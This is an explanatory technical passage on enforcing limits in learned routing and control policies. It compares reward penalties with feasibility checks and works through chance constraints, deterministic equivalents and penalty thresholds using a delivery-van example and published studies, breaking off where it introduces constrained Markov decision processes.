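# Deterministic feasibility checks and reward penalties in learned routing and control

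## Where a constraint can be enforced on a learned policy

Reinforcement learning methods fit a decision rule by trial and error. Engineers use them where one decision changes the situation for the next, such as choosing a delivery van's next customer, a spacecraft's thrust, or the torque at a robot's joint. These problems nearly always have limits. The van holds only so much, the spacecraft must not come too close to its target, and the joint breaks above a certain torque. A designer can keep a learned rule within a limit in two ways. One is a reward penalty, which subtracts points from the rule's score whenever it breaks the limit in training. The other is a feasibility check, a fixed test that each proposed decision must pass before it takes effect.

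### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s and the decision maker takes an action a. Two things follow: a number r(s, a), the reward, and a new state s′, which occurs with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the system got there. The decision rule is the policy, π for short. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function from states to probabilities over actions; a rule that always picks the same action in the same state is a special case. One run from start to finish is an episode. The goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states it, is the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards:

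V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

A policy rarely has access to the full state. It must select its action from an observation that may be noisy or incomplete.

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from the results of its actions rather than from correct answers supplied in advance. The policy, usually a neural network, starts with more or less arbitrary probabilities and tries actions over many episodes, mostly in a simulator. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions with good results become more probable. One common version for routing samples several routes for the same set of customers, compares the length of each with the average, and raises the probability of the decisions that led to the shorter ones. The algorithm requires only samples from P, not a formula for it. However, the policy must take bad actions, often repeatedly, before it learns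 to avoid them.

The network's output depends on the problem. In vehicle routing, the task is to order stops so that the total cost is low. Vidal, Laporte and Matl (2019), in *A concise guide to existing and emerging vehicle routing problem variants*, point out that considering cost alone often yields plans nobody can carry out. They list the probability of failure among the criteria that can be added as an objective or a constraint. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems*, describe the usual learned approach. The network reads each customer's coordinates and constraint data, together with the route so far, and outputs a probability for each candidate next stop. The policy's action is to select one stop from this finite list. The program appends it to the route and runs the network again. The reward is minus the length of the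 finished tour.

At every control step, a control policy outputs a command to a physical system, typically a few real numbers such as thrusts or torques. No program can go through every possible command, but one can ask which permitted command is closest to a given one.

Some systems have both layers. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy for a spacecraft that photographs a navigation satellite from 100 possible viewpoints on a sphere of 50 m radius. The policy receives 307 numbers: the current viewpoint, the viewpoints already visited, what each viewpoint would add to the coverage, a noisy estimate of position and velocity, and the current penalty weight. It chooses a viewpoint, and a formula from orbital mechanics then gives the thruster impulse needed to reach it.

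### A van with uncertain demand

Suppose a van carries 100 units, and customers' demands are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. A dispatch policy builds the route before the van leaves, at each step either adding a waiting customer or closing the route. The driver learns each demand only on arrival. The reward is minus the total distance driven over all the routes needed to serve everyone, so fuller routes usually give a higher reward. A violation occurs when the demands on a route add up to more than 100 and the driver has to go back for stock.

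With n customers the expected total is 10n. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of the total is 3√n.

| Customers on the route | Expected demand | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 70 | 7.9 | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 80 | 8.5 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 90 | 9.0 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 50% |

Suppose the designer tolerates a violation on at most 5% of routes. This requirement is a chance constraint with risk budget ε = 0.05. For normally distributed demands, it reduces to an ordinary inequality in the number of customers n, called its deterministic equivalent, which here permits at most eight customers.

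### From observation to execution

Suppose the policy has put eight customers on the route. Its observation contains the positions of the last stop and the waiting customers, and the number of stops so far. From these, the network computes a probability of 0.5 for adding the nearest waiting customer, 0.2 for adding another, and 0.3 for closing the route.

The three numbers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 already reflect the reward used in training, which is the earliest place where the limit can be applied. Suppose the designer subtracted 40 km from the score of every route that overflowed in the simulator, and that adding a ninth customer to this route saves 6 km of driving. The ninth customer raises the chance of overflow from 0.9% to 13%, which adds about 5 km to the expected penalty. This is less than the 6 km saved, so training pushes the policy towards adding the customer. If the penalty is 100 km,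 the increase is about 12 km, and training pushes the other way. The penalty is not applied on the day itself, so it affects the route only through those three numbers.

A constraint can next be enforced just before the policy chooses an action, when a program can rule out forbidden actions with a list called a mask. Carer and Abdin's system, like most, sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity before it converts scores to probabilities. Each forbidden action then has a probability of exactly zero, and the other probabilities rise so that they still sum to 1. All customers in the van example have the same demand distribution, so a capacity mask rejects either every candidate for ninth customer or none. At ε = 5% it rejects them all, and the probability of closing the route rises from 0.3 to 1. Masking requires checking every candidate action, which in the satellite case can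 mean searching over 120 possible coasting times for each of the 99 other viewpoints. Bi and colleagues show that in routing, a mask that checks only the next stop can allow a choice that leaves no feasible way to complete the tour.

A check can also run after the policy has chosen an action. It then examines only that proposal, here "add the nearest customer", and if it rejects it, the system must run another action instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to do this: replacement, where the substitute need not be related to the original proposal, and projection, where the substitute is the nearest action that passes. Projection suits control, where a thrust command of 1.3 against a limit of 1.0 becomes 1.0. It suits routing less well because "nearest" may have no useful meaning on a list of discrete choices. *Differentiable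 Policy Transport over Multi-Layer Network Feasibility Geometry* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies learned control of communication networks, bases its whole design on the gap between the action a policy proposes and the one the system executes. Its premise is that admissibility must be settled before any action reaches the network.

The remaining option is a fallback, a simple trusted controller that takes over when the proposed action fails the check. For the van, the fallback is "close the route". Krasowski and colleagues consider a prepared controller of this kind the only workable substitute when there is too little time to compute the set of acceptable actions. A fallback also provides something to do when no action passes. Zhang and colleagues assume that some action always passes, if necessary one that drops the request or does nothing. Carer and Abdin end the episode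 if no action passes.

If a van's route is acceptable with eight customers, the policy can end it there and the route stays acceptable, but a car that brakes too late has no acceptable action left. A check for a moving system must therefore determine whether an acceptable action will still exist after the current one, which is the idea behind a shield. A runtime monitor only reports whether the running system meets its specification, so another component has to act on the report.

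### What kind of limit, and when it has to hold

A limit may have to hold during training, after deployment, or both. A policy that learns from penalties almost inevitably breaks limits early in training. Carer and Abdin's untrained policy entered the forbidden zone around the satellite on roughly one transfer in three, and with a risk budget of 2%, it took about 100,000 of 300,000 training steps for the average rate to fall below the budget. Such violations only use up computing time in a simulator, but they could destroy a physical robot, so Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods whose guarantee covers training as well as operation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining penalties during training with strict filters at execution time.

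How strictly a constraint holds is separate from where it is enforced. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels of strictness, in which a design encourages the system to respect a constraint, ensures that it does so with a stated probability, or guarantees it. One system may mix these levels, and limits on commands are typically hard, while limits on the resulting state may be soft. For example, the van's demand follows a normal distribution, which has no upper end, so any route with a customer on it can stay within 100 units only with some probability. But a program can enforce the rule "never send out a route with more than eight customers" without exception, because the rule concerns the decision and not the demand. A hard rule about decisions can therefore help meet a probabilistic limit on outcomes.

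Even "tolerated violation" has more than one meaning. Wachi and colleagues collect seven formulations from the literature, including a bound on expected total cost, a bound on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and a condition that must hold at every step with probability one. Two policies can be equal under one formulation and differ under another. A van that overflows by one unit on a tenth of its routes and a van that overflows by ten units on a hundredth of them have the same expected excess, 0.1 units per route. Under a 5% limit on the probability of overflow, the first van fails and the second passes.

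Where a constraint can be enforced also depends on whether the designer can calculate it in advance or can only observe violations when they happen. Carer and Abdin use a mask to check whether a single impulse of at most 0.5 m/s, within the remaining fuel, reaches a viewpoint, because this follows from the equations of motion. Whether the spacecraft stays outside a 30 m sphere around the target also depends on navigation and thruster errors, so they penalise violations in training and adjust the penalty weight until the violation rate fits the budget. The mask does not test this second limit, and a policy that picked at random among the permitted viewpoints still entered the sphere on 33% of its transfers.

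They justify the division with a transfer whose planned path passes 29.8 m from the target's centre. Under the simulated errors, the real path enters the sphere with probability 0.62, while a test on the planned path gives only a pass or fail. This is a fair objection to testing the planned path, but other checks can handle risk. The van's demand is as random as the thruster error, yet a check can compute the 13% for nine customers because the distribution is available. One of the planners that Carer and Abdin use for comparison does something similar by simulating twelve noisy trajectories for each candidate viewpoint. Whether a check can handle a risk depends on whether the designer has a model of it that is usable and fast enough at the moment of decision.

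### Preference and permission

A penalty and a check act on different objects. With c = 1 for a violation, c = 0 otherwise, and a penalty size λ, penalised training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ (r − λc) ]

A check is a function φ(s, a) that returns 1 or 0, and the system executes an action only if φ(s, a) = 1.

The penalty moves probability from some actions to others but leaves every action available. Softmax, the usual exponential formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives each action a probability above zero, however large λ was. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that penalties and multipliers respond to violations that have occurred and do not restrict which actions a policy can take. A deployed policy that always takes its top-ranked action may never pick a forbidden one in familiar situations, but it could still pick one in an unfamiliar situation.

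The check changes which actions are allowed and need not alter the network. If it runs only at deployment, the policy can keep giving 0.7 to a ninth customer, and the van will still leave with eight. But φ is only as good as its check model, the assumptions about demand or dynamics from which it computes the verdict. Suppose mean demand rises from 10 to 12 and nobody updates the check. It still accepts eight customers, whose expected demand is now 96, and the van overflows on about 32% of routes instead of 0.9%. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, so they can guarantee that their checks never accept an unsafe action, though the checks may reject a safe one. The satellite's fuel limit has a milder version of this problem, because the mask tests the planned impulse and actual consumption typically differs from the plan by a few percent.

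Penalties have the advantage of needing no explicit model of the constraint, because the policy learns from outcomes. But a policy trained on simulated demands with mean 10 has the same outdated assumption in its weights as the check has in its formula. Training on records of real deliveries would avoid that assumption, at least as long as customers keep ordering as they did when the records were made.

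## Chance constraints and their deterministic equivalents

The limit of eight customers per van came from the deterministic equivalent of a chance constraint, which is an inequality between known quantities: the average demand, its spread and the capacity. This inequality is equivalent to the chance constraint for some demand distributions, but for others the designer has to use an approximation, which may be too strict or too lax.

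### Origins in oil planning

Chance constraints came out of winter planning at Standard Oil of New Jersey. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) modelled the company's production of heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather and storage is limited. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the planners had first treated the weather as an opponent in a game, which meant preparing for the worst weather the model allowed. This seemed wrong to them because the weather is not chosen to counter a company's plans. Company policy was to meet all demand, but in some weather demand could exceed what the company could supply, and this had already happened several times. The planners therefore wanted a policy that would meet demand with a specified high probability.

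Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, turned this into a general method. They solved for a decision rule, which, like a policy, maps the observations so far to a decision. Their 1963 paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed that for a general class of linear decision rules, the problem can be rewritten without random quantities as a convex program, in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall.

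### The formula for a normally distributed load

Let D be the total demand on a route and Q the capacity of the van. The chance constraint is

P(D ≤ Q) ≥ 1 − ε

If customer i has mean demand μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the total has mean and variance

μ = Σ μᵢ

σ² = Σ σᵢ² + 2 Σ Cov(i, j), where the second sum runs over all pairs of customers on the route.

The covariances are zero if demands are independent and positive if customers tend to order a lot on the same days. Now suppose that D follows a normal distribution. Then (D − μ)/σ is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the load fits exactly when this variable is at most (Q − μ)/σ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The constraint becomes

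Φ((Q − μ)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε

Since Φ increases with x, this holds exactly when (Q − μ)/σ is at least z, the value for which Φ(z) = 1 − ε. Multiplying by σ and moving μ across gives the deterministic equivalent:

μ + zσ ≤ Q

Every step is reversible, so the inequality accepts exactly the routes that satisfy the chance constraint. The van keeps zσ units of capacity free as a safety margin. At ε = 5%, z is 1.645. For the van with capacity 100 and independent demands, the check is as follows.

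| Customers | Mean load | Margin (1.645σ) | Sum | Verdict | Chance of overflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 70 | 13.1 | 83.1 | pass | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 80 | 14.0 | 94.0 | pass | 0.9% |
| 9 | 90 | 14.8 | 104.8 | fail | 13.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 15.6 | 115.6 | fail | 50% |

A check on mean demand alone would accept ten customers, and the van would overflow on half its routes. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, found the same problem in maintenance and medical treatment plans. In one comparison, every plan had a mean cost within the budget, but several had more than a 20% chance of exceeding it.

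The eight-customer route uses less than a fifth of its risk budget, but adding a ninth customer would exceed it. Covariances can quickly use up the rest. If every pair of customers had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the eight-customer total would rise from 8.5 to 13.1 and the sum to 101.6, so the check would allow only seven customers.

The formula can also be read as a worst case. Dinh, Fukasawa and Luedtke (2017), in *Exact algorithms for the chance-constrained vehicle routing problem*, note that for ε up to 0.5, the normal chance constraint is equivalent to requiring that the load fit for every combination of demands inside a certain ellipsoid around the means. For eight independent customers, the worst point of this ellipsoid has each of them ordering about 11.7 units, which again adds up to 94.0. Unlike the worst-case weather that the oil planners rejected, this worst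 case is limited by the risk budget.

### Chance constraints in vehicle routing

*Recent Advances in Vehicle Routing with Stochastic Demands* (Florio, Gendreau and colleagues, 2023) traces research on routing with random demands back to 1969. *Stochastic vehicle routing* (Stewart and Golden, 1983), an early attempt at the chance-constrained version, showed that it sometimes reduces to ordinary routing with a smaller vehicle. The van is such a case because its customers' demands are independent and their variance is always 0.9 times their mean, so the margin depends only on the mean load. Solving μ + 1.645√(0.9μ) = 100 gives μ = 85.6, so a dispatcher could run standard routing software with a capacity of 85.6 instead of 100. An exact method for independent normal demands followed in 1989. Dinh and colleagues call the conditions for Stewart and Golden's reduction restrictive. Their own algorithms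 need only a quantile of the total demand for any group of customers, meaning the load that the total stays below with a given probability, so they also work with correlated demands. At ε = 5% they solved problems with up to 55 locations. Testing one route is easy, and nearly all of the difficulty is in searching through the possible routes, which a learned policy takes over.

How much does the constraint cost? Fukasawa, Ota and Wan (2022), in *A comparison of different approaches for the vehicle routing problem*, solved small instances with a vehicle capacity of 100 in several ways. One method planned on mean demand, one imposed a chance constraint with ε = 5%, and one minimised the expected total cost, including return trips to the depot after an overflow. For each plan they recorded the overflow probability of its riskiest route. The averages for independent demands were:

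| Planning method | Planned distance | Distance with expected return trips | Overflow probability, riskiest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean demand | 500 | 524 | 0.26 |
| Lowest expected total cost | 505 | 514 | 0.10 |
| Chance constraint, ε = 5% | 526 | 528 | 0.02 |

The chance constraint makes the planned routes 5% longer than planning on the mean does, but the difference falls below 1% once return trips are included. The cost-minimising plan works like a reward penalty. It includes a charge for overflow, and the planner accepts a 10% risk of overflow on some routes because avoiding it would raise the total cost. *The Vehicle Routing Problem with Stochastic Travel Times* compares the same two approaches for time, using a chance constraint in one model and a charge proportional to overtime in the others.

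The gap was much wider in instances that Fukasawa and colleagues built to overflow often, where demand occasionally surged by 40 to 60 units per customer. There the chance constraint raised the total cost by 18%, from 599 under the cost-minimising plan to 707, and cut the overflow probability of the riskiest route from 0.21 to 0.05. These figures are averages over the instances that every method solved, which were 54 of 80 with independent demands and only 9 of 30 with surges. All the methods planned on the same 200 demand scenarios used to score them, so the results don't reflect any error in the demand model.

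### When the distribution is not normal

The factor 1.645 depends on the shape of the normal curve. If the designer trusts only the mean and variance of the total, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, known as Cantelli's inequality, still limits the risk. For any distribution and any t > 0,

P(D − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Set t = Q − μ and require the right-hand side to be at most ε. Solving for t gives a check of the same form as before with a larger factor:

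μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε) ≤ Q

Dinh and colleagues use this as a distributionally robust chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a given set, here all those with the stated means and covariances. At ε = 5%, the factor is √19 ≈ 4.36. Six customers give 60 + 32.0 = 92.0 and pass, while seven give 70 + 34.6 = 104.6 and fail.

In exchange, Cantelli's factor keeps the overflow probability within the 5% limit whatever the shape of the demand distribution. Suppose the total demand of seven customers is just over 100 on 6.5% of days and about 68 on the rest. The mean is still 70 and the standard deviation 7.9, so the normal formula accepts the route even though it breaks the limit. Cantelli's factor rejects it. However, the inequality does not use the customers' independence, which would rule out a total with only two possible values. If demands are normal, a van serving six customers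 overflows on about three routes in a hundred million. A company with 240 customers would need 40 routes instead of 30 to get that protection.

The difference grows as the risk budget shrinks.

| Risk budget ε | Normal factor | Customers allowed | Cantelli factor | Customers allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.645 | 8 | 4.36 | 6 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 8 | 9.95 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 7 | 31.6 | 0 |

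At 0.1%, the robust check rules out serving even one customer with a mean demand of 10, because the margin alone is 95 units. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, find more generally that robust versions based on moments such as the mean and variance can lead to exponentially higher costs as the required reliability approaches 100%. So can versions that consider all distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence or Wasserstein distance of a reference distribution. Requiring the distributions in the set to match the known distribution of each individual quantity avoids most of the excess, as do some other distance measures. Dinh and colleagues point out that, with certain distances, the robust check becomes an ordinary chance constraint on the reference distribution with an adjusted risk budget.

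Robust optimisation in the older sense uses no probabilities and requires a route to work for every demand within a stated range. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analytics and Machine Learning in Vehicle Routing Research*, warn that the resulting routes can be overly conservative because they are planned for the worst scenario in the range, however unlikely. Florio and colleagues similarly object that robust plans leave vehicle capacity unused and need more vehicles.

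### Averaging the tail

Often the designer knows the distribution, or can simulate it, but has no convenient formula for the probability of a violation. A common substitute is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average load over the worst share ε of cases. At ε = 5%, this is the mean load on the worst 5% of days. If even that average fits in the van, overflow cannot occur on more than 5% of days. The condition CVaR ≤ Q holds if some number t below Q satisfies

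E[max(D − t, 0)] ≤ ε(Q − t)

When the load exceeds Q, max(D − t, 0) is larger than Q − t. Its expectation is therefore at least (Q − t) times the probability of overflow, and dividing both sides by Q − t shows that this probability is at most ε. The reverse does not hold, so CVaR is a safe approximation. If the distribution is right, it rejects every unacceptable route, though it can also reject an acceptable one.

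CVaR is useful in practice because it usually makes the constraint convex. For a normal total at ε = 5%, it replaces the factor 1.645 with 2.06. Eight customers then require a capacity of 97.5 and nine require 108.6, so the van can still serve eight. Deo and Murthy show that for light-tailed quantities such as normal demands, the extra cost becomes negligible as ε shrinks. For heavy-tailed quantities, decisions stay more expensive by a constant factor, though a simple search along the line through the CVaR solution removes most of the excess.

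CVaR also depends on how large a violation is, whereas the chance constraint depends only on its probability. Fukasawa and colleagues construct a route whose load equals the capacity with probability 1 − ε and exceeds it otherwise. For example, a van that holds 100 units might face a demand of exactly 100 on 95% of days and 200 on the rest. It satisfies the chance constraint at ε = 5% even though its mean load, 105, is above its capacity. Its CVaR is 200, so it fails the stricter CVaR check.

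### Counting overflows in samples

The most general method is to draw N possible days from a simulator or past records, add up the route's demand on each, and accept the route if at most a share ε of the days overflow. This needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the result depends on which days are sampled. With N = 20, the check allows one overflow. A nine-customer route, whose true risk is 13.3%, passes 23% of the time, and an eight-customer route fails about 1% of the time. With N = 200, the nine-customer route passes less than once in a thousand tries.

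Small risk budgets require far more samples. If a route overflows with probability 0.05%, a sample of 1,000 days contains no overflow 61% of the time, and the route then appears to meet even a 0.01% budget. In a transportation example with 1,000 observations, Deo and Murthy found that optimised decisions fell well short of the required reliability whenever the tolerated violation probability was below 1%. Tightening the target further did not bring any decision's violation probability below 0.1%. The twelve simulated trajectories per viewpoint in the satellite comparison are also too few for a 2% risk budget, because a transfer with a 5% risk would complete all twelve without a violation 54% of the time.

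Sampling can be made safe by requiring a larger share of sampled days to fit than the constraint itself requires. If 59 independent sampled days all fit, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 5%, because a riskier route would pass with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, which is 4.8%. But the eight-customer route, with its risk of 0.9%, would fail this test 42% of the time. The 95% confidence also applies only to a single route chosen before the samples are drawn. A program that tests many candidates and keeps the best one is more likely to find a route that passed by luck, and training a policy against a fixed sample can fit the policy to that sample's errors. The required number of samples grows slowly with the number of candidates, so 149 days are enough to cover 100 candidates with the same overall confidence. Kim and Jang prove bounds of this kind for selection from a finite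 list, which also grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

If demands are independent and in whole units, a program can use convolution to calculate the probability of each possible load without sampling error, updating these probabilities as it adds each customer. Florio and colleagues describe a sequence of tests that avoids most of this work. The tests accept routes with a clearly low mean load, reject those with a clearly high one, and leave only the rest for convolution, or for simulation if demands are dependent.

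The methods compare as follows for adding one customer to a route that already has n customers.

| Check | Direction of error | Work per added customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal formula | None if the total is normal, otherwise either way | Two additions, plus n covariances if demands are correlated |
| Convolution | None if demands are independent with known distributions | About 5,000 multiplications at capacity 100 |
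| Cantelli | Too strict, given the right mean and variance | As for the normal formula |
| CVaR from a known distribution | Too strict | One formula for normal totals, numerical integration for most others |
| Share of N samples | Either way | N additions |
| No violation in N samples | Usually too strict; too lax with a small, known probability | N additions |

A mask repeats this work for every candidate action. With 50 waiting customers and 1,000 samples, that is 50,000 additions per step, which a computer can do in well under a second. For a spacecraft or a robot, each sample may require simulating a whole trajectory, and the same number of samples could take too much computation.

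### Several limits in one decision

A route usually has to meet more than one limit. Suppose the van must also be back before the driver's shift ends, and an eight-customer route has a 4.5% chance of being late and a 0.9% chance of overflow. The route satisfies individual chance constraints that cap each risk at 5%. A joint chance constraint requires both limits to hold with probability at least 95%, so whether the route passes depends on how often the two violations coincide. If the van overflows only on days when it is also late, the chance of breaking at least one limit is 4.5%, and the route passes. If the two violations never coincide, that chance is 5.4%, and the route fails.

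The usual shortcut uses the Bonferroni inequality, under which the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. The designer can therefore divide the 5% between the two limits, say 2.5% each, and check each separately. This is always safe, but it would reject the route above even if overflow and lateness always coincided. According to Deo and Murthy, the loss from this shortcut behaves like that from CVaR, becoming negligible for light-tailed quantities at high reliability and staying at a constant factor for heavy-tailed ones.

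Joint constraints are harder to check exactly. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) showed that a joint constraint can also become a deterministic nonlinear problem, but only under certain restrictions. Even for two correlated normal quantities, computing the joint probability requires numerical integration. Sampling avoids this difficulty because the program counts a day as a violation if it breaks either limit. These checks apply to a single route, but the risks of many routes add up over a year.

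### What a pass certifies

A pass establishes that the probability of violation is at most ε under the check model, or at most a bound derived from that model, but actual demand may differ. For the eight-customer route, the true risk reaches 5% if mean demand per customer is 10.8 instead of 10, if the standard deviation is 4.3 instead of 3, or if all pairs of customers have a correlation of 0.15 that the model leaves out. An 8% error in the mean therefore raises the risk as much as a 43% error in the standard deviation. Cantelli's factor does not protect against a wrong mean. If mean demand is really 12, six customers still almost never overflow the van under normal demand, but the guarantee for all distributions fails because the worst-case risk rises to 6.4%.

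Even with a correct model, the result of a feasibility check depends on which days the probability covers. Charnes and colleagues distinguish the total probability, taken over all possible outcomes, from the conditional probability given what the decision maker has already observed. Suppose mean demand is 9.5 from Monday to Thursday and 12 on Friday, which averages 10. An eight-customer route overflows on 0.2% of the earlier days and 32% of Fridays, or 6.6% of days overall. Under a risk budget of 7%, the route passes a check based on the total probability, even though the van runs out of stock on almost a third of Fridays. A check that accounts for the day of the week would limit the Friday route to seven customers, with a risk of about 2%.

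The model used in the check can also be updated while the van is on the road. Florio and colleagues assume that demand depends partly on an unknown factor that affects all customers, and they revise their estimate of it after each delivery. They use the revised estimate to decide when the van should return for more stock, and report that accounting for the correlation between customers' demands in this way can cut costs by more than 10%.

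## Penalties for violations in the reward

A feasibility check uses a demand model at decision time. A designer can instead use the model in training, by simulating demand and subtracting a penalty λ from the reward r each time a route overflows. Training then maximises the expected sum of r − λc, where c is 1 for an overflow and 0 otherwise.

### A price for risk

Suppose that adding a ninth customer to a route saves g km of driving. It also adds 12.4 percentage points of overflow risk, so the expected score changes by

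g − 0.124λ

Training pushes the policy towards adding the ninth customer whenever this number is positive. To keep the route at eight customers, λ must exceed about 48 km if adding the ninth saves 6 km, and about 161 km if it saves 20 km, although the risk is the same in both cases.

The penalty thus determines how much distance a riskier route must save to be worthwhile, and the overflow rate depends on how often such savings are available. At λ = 100, a ninth customer is worth adding if it saves more than 12.4 km. Suppose 30% of routes have such a customer and the van serves eight customers on the rest. The van then overflows on 4.6% of routes, just within a budget of 5%. If the company expands into a rural area and the share rises to 60%, the van overflows on 8.4% of routes, even though the penalty and the demand distribution have not changed.

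Sometimes the designer wants to allow a violation when the benefit outweighs the harm. If an overflow only adds a 40 km return trip, λ = 40 is the right penalty, and a ninth customer who saves 6 km is worth the risk. In *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) use penalties for an Earth–Mars transfer and a rocket landing because penalties need only simulated examples, not a formula for the risk. They acknowledge that this does not enforce the constraints as hard limits and that much depends on the choice of weights. In the Mars transfer, the weights range from 40 on fuel use to 50 million on excess spread in the arrival states, whose numerical values are very small.

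### When a finite penalty is enough

Some limits must never be violated, and here penalties have a strong theoretical defence. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, consider a system that must never enter a set of failure states. It starts in the recoverable set, where at least one course of action avoids failure forever. Their main assumptions are that the dynamics are deterministic and that the system fails within some maximum time once it leaves the recoverable set. They prove that there is a finite threshold p* such that, with any larger penalty for failure, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

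The proof works because a system that has left the recoverable set can collect only a limited reward before it fails, and the designer can make the penalty as large as necessary. Penalties above p* do not reduce the reward, because an optimal policy never incurs them.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty under similar assumptions. Like many methods, theirs discounts the future, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The penalty C must satisfy

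C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and H* is the largest number of steps that can pass between the point of no return and the violation. An unsafe action leads to at most r_max per step for H* steps, then a reward of −C at every step from the violation onwards. A safe action can be followed by at least r_min at every step for ever. The inequality ensures that the safe action's total reward is larger.

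For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, γ^H* is 0.904 and C must exceed 1/0.904 − 1 = 0.106. A penalty of 0.106 at every step forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 0.106/(1 − 0.99), or about 10.6, at the moment of violation. Discounted back to the point of no return, that single penalty is 10.6 × 0.904 = 9.6, which equals the discounted value of ten steps of maximum reward. If safe behaviour could earn as little as −1 per step, the single penalty would have to exceed 121.

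The necessary penalty grows quickly with the delay between the point where failure becomes certain and the failure itself. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses one point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains one point per unit of time while falling off the near edge. With their parameters, a penalty of 4.4 is enough if the fall takes one unit of time, but a fall of five units requires 295, because discounting shrinks later penalties. They therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, if the designer can identify it.

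### Where the premises fail

The van does not meet these assumptions. Every route carries some risk of overflow, so raising the penalty keeps changing the best policy. An eighth customer adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, which adds 9 km to the expected penalty at λ = 1,000 and 91 km at λ = 10,000. At λ = 1,000,000, even the seventh customer adds 78 km. As λ rises, the routes get shorter and the total distance grows. Massiani and colleagues expect this kind of harm wherever no policy can rule out failure, and suggest limiting the probability of failure instead.

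Penalties can also fail to single out the best plan under such limits. Suppose adding a ninth customer to a route always saves exactly 6 km, and the company allows overflow on 5% of all routes. The best plan sends nine customers on about a third of the routes and eight on the rest, which gives exactly 5%. With a penalty below 48.4 km, the optimal policy always takes nine customers and overflows on 13.3% of routes, while with a higher penalty it always takes eight and overflows on 0.9%. At exactly 48.4 km, both choices score the same, so every mixture is optimal, including always taking nine. Massiani and colleagues construct a two-state example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to limits that tolerate some risk.

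Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which an action is unacceptable if even the best continuation fails with probability p or more. They assume that after such an action, failure occurs within a fixed time with probability at least q. Their formula for the penalty C requires q to exceed p by some margin, but they also note that q cannot be larger than p, so the sketch does not yet provide a valid penalty. It could work only if a clear gap separated the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions.

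The theorems also apply to exactly optimal policies, whereas training produces approximate ones. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update that corrects its estimate in one state can distort it in another. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough.

### Why very large penalties slow training

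In theory, a very large penalty does no harm if the policy can avoid violations altogether, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. Thomas and colleagues found that a larger penalty C led to fewer violations in simulated robot control, but the policy learned to earn reward more slowly.

One reason is noise. An eight-customer route rarely overflows, but when it does, the whole penalty applies to a single simulated day, so the standard deviation of the route's score is about 0.096λ. To estimate the average score with a standard error of 6 km, an algorithm needs about 3 simulated days at λ = 100, 250 at λ = 1,000 and 25,000 at λ = 10,000. With fewer samples, the noise hides a difference of a few kilometres between two equally full routes. Huge penalties can also limit exploration. A policy that incurs them early in training may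 learn to close every route after one or two customers and then rarely try routes with more customers that would be acceptable and reduce the total distance.

Chance constraints can make good policies hard to find even without sampling noise. Dieker, Hackman and colleagues (2026), in *QPLEX Decision Processes*, calculate gradients for a queueing problem from a deterministic approximation. With ordinary waiting costs, their method finds near-optimal pricing policies in seconds. When they penalise missed service-level targets instead, the problem becomes substantially harder, and finding a good policy takes about a minute.

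### Adjusting the penalty during training

Instead of guessing λ, the designer can state the limit and let an algorithm find the penalty. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost c and a limit d to the decision problem. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

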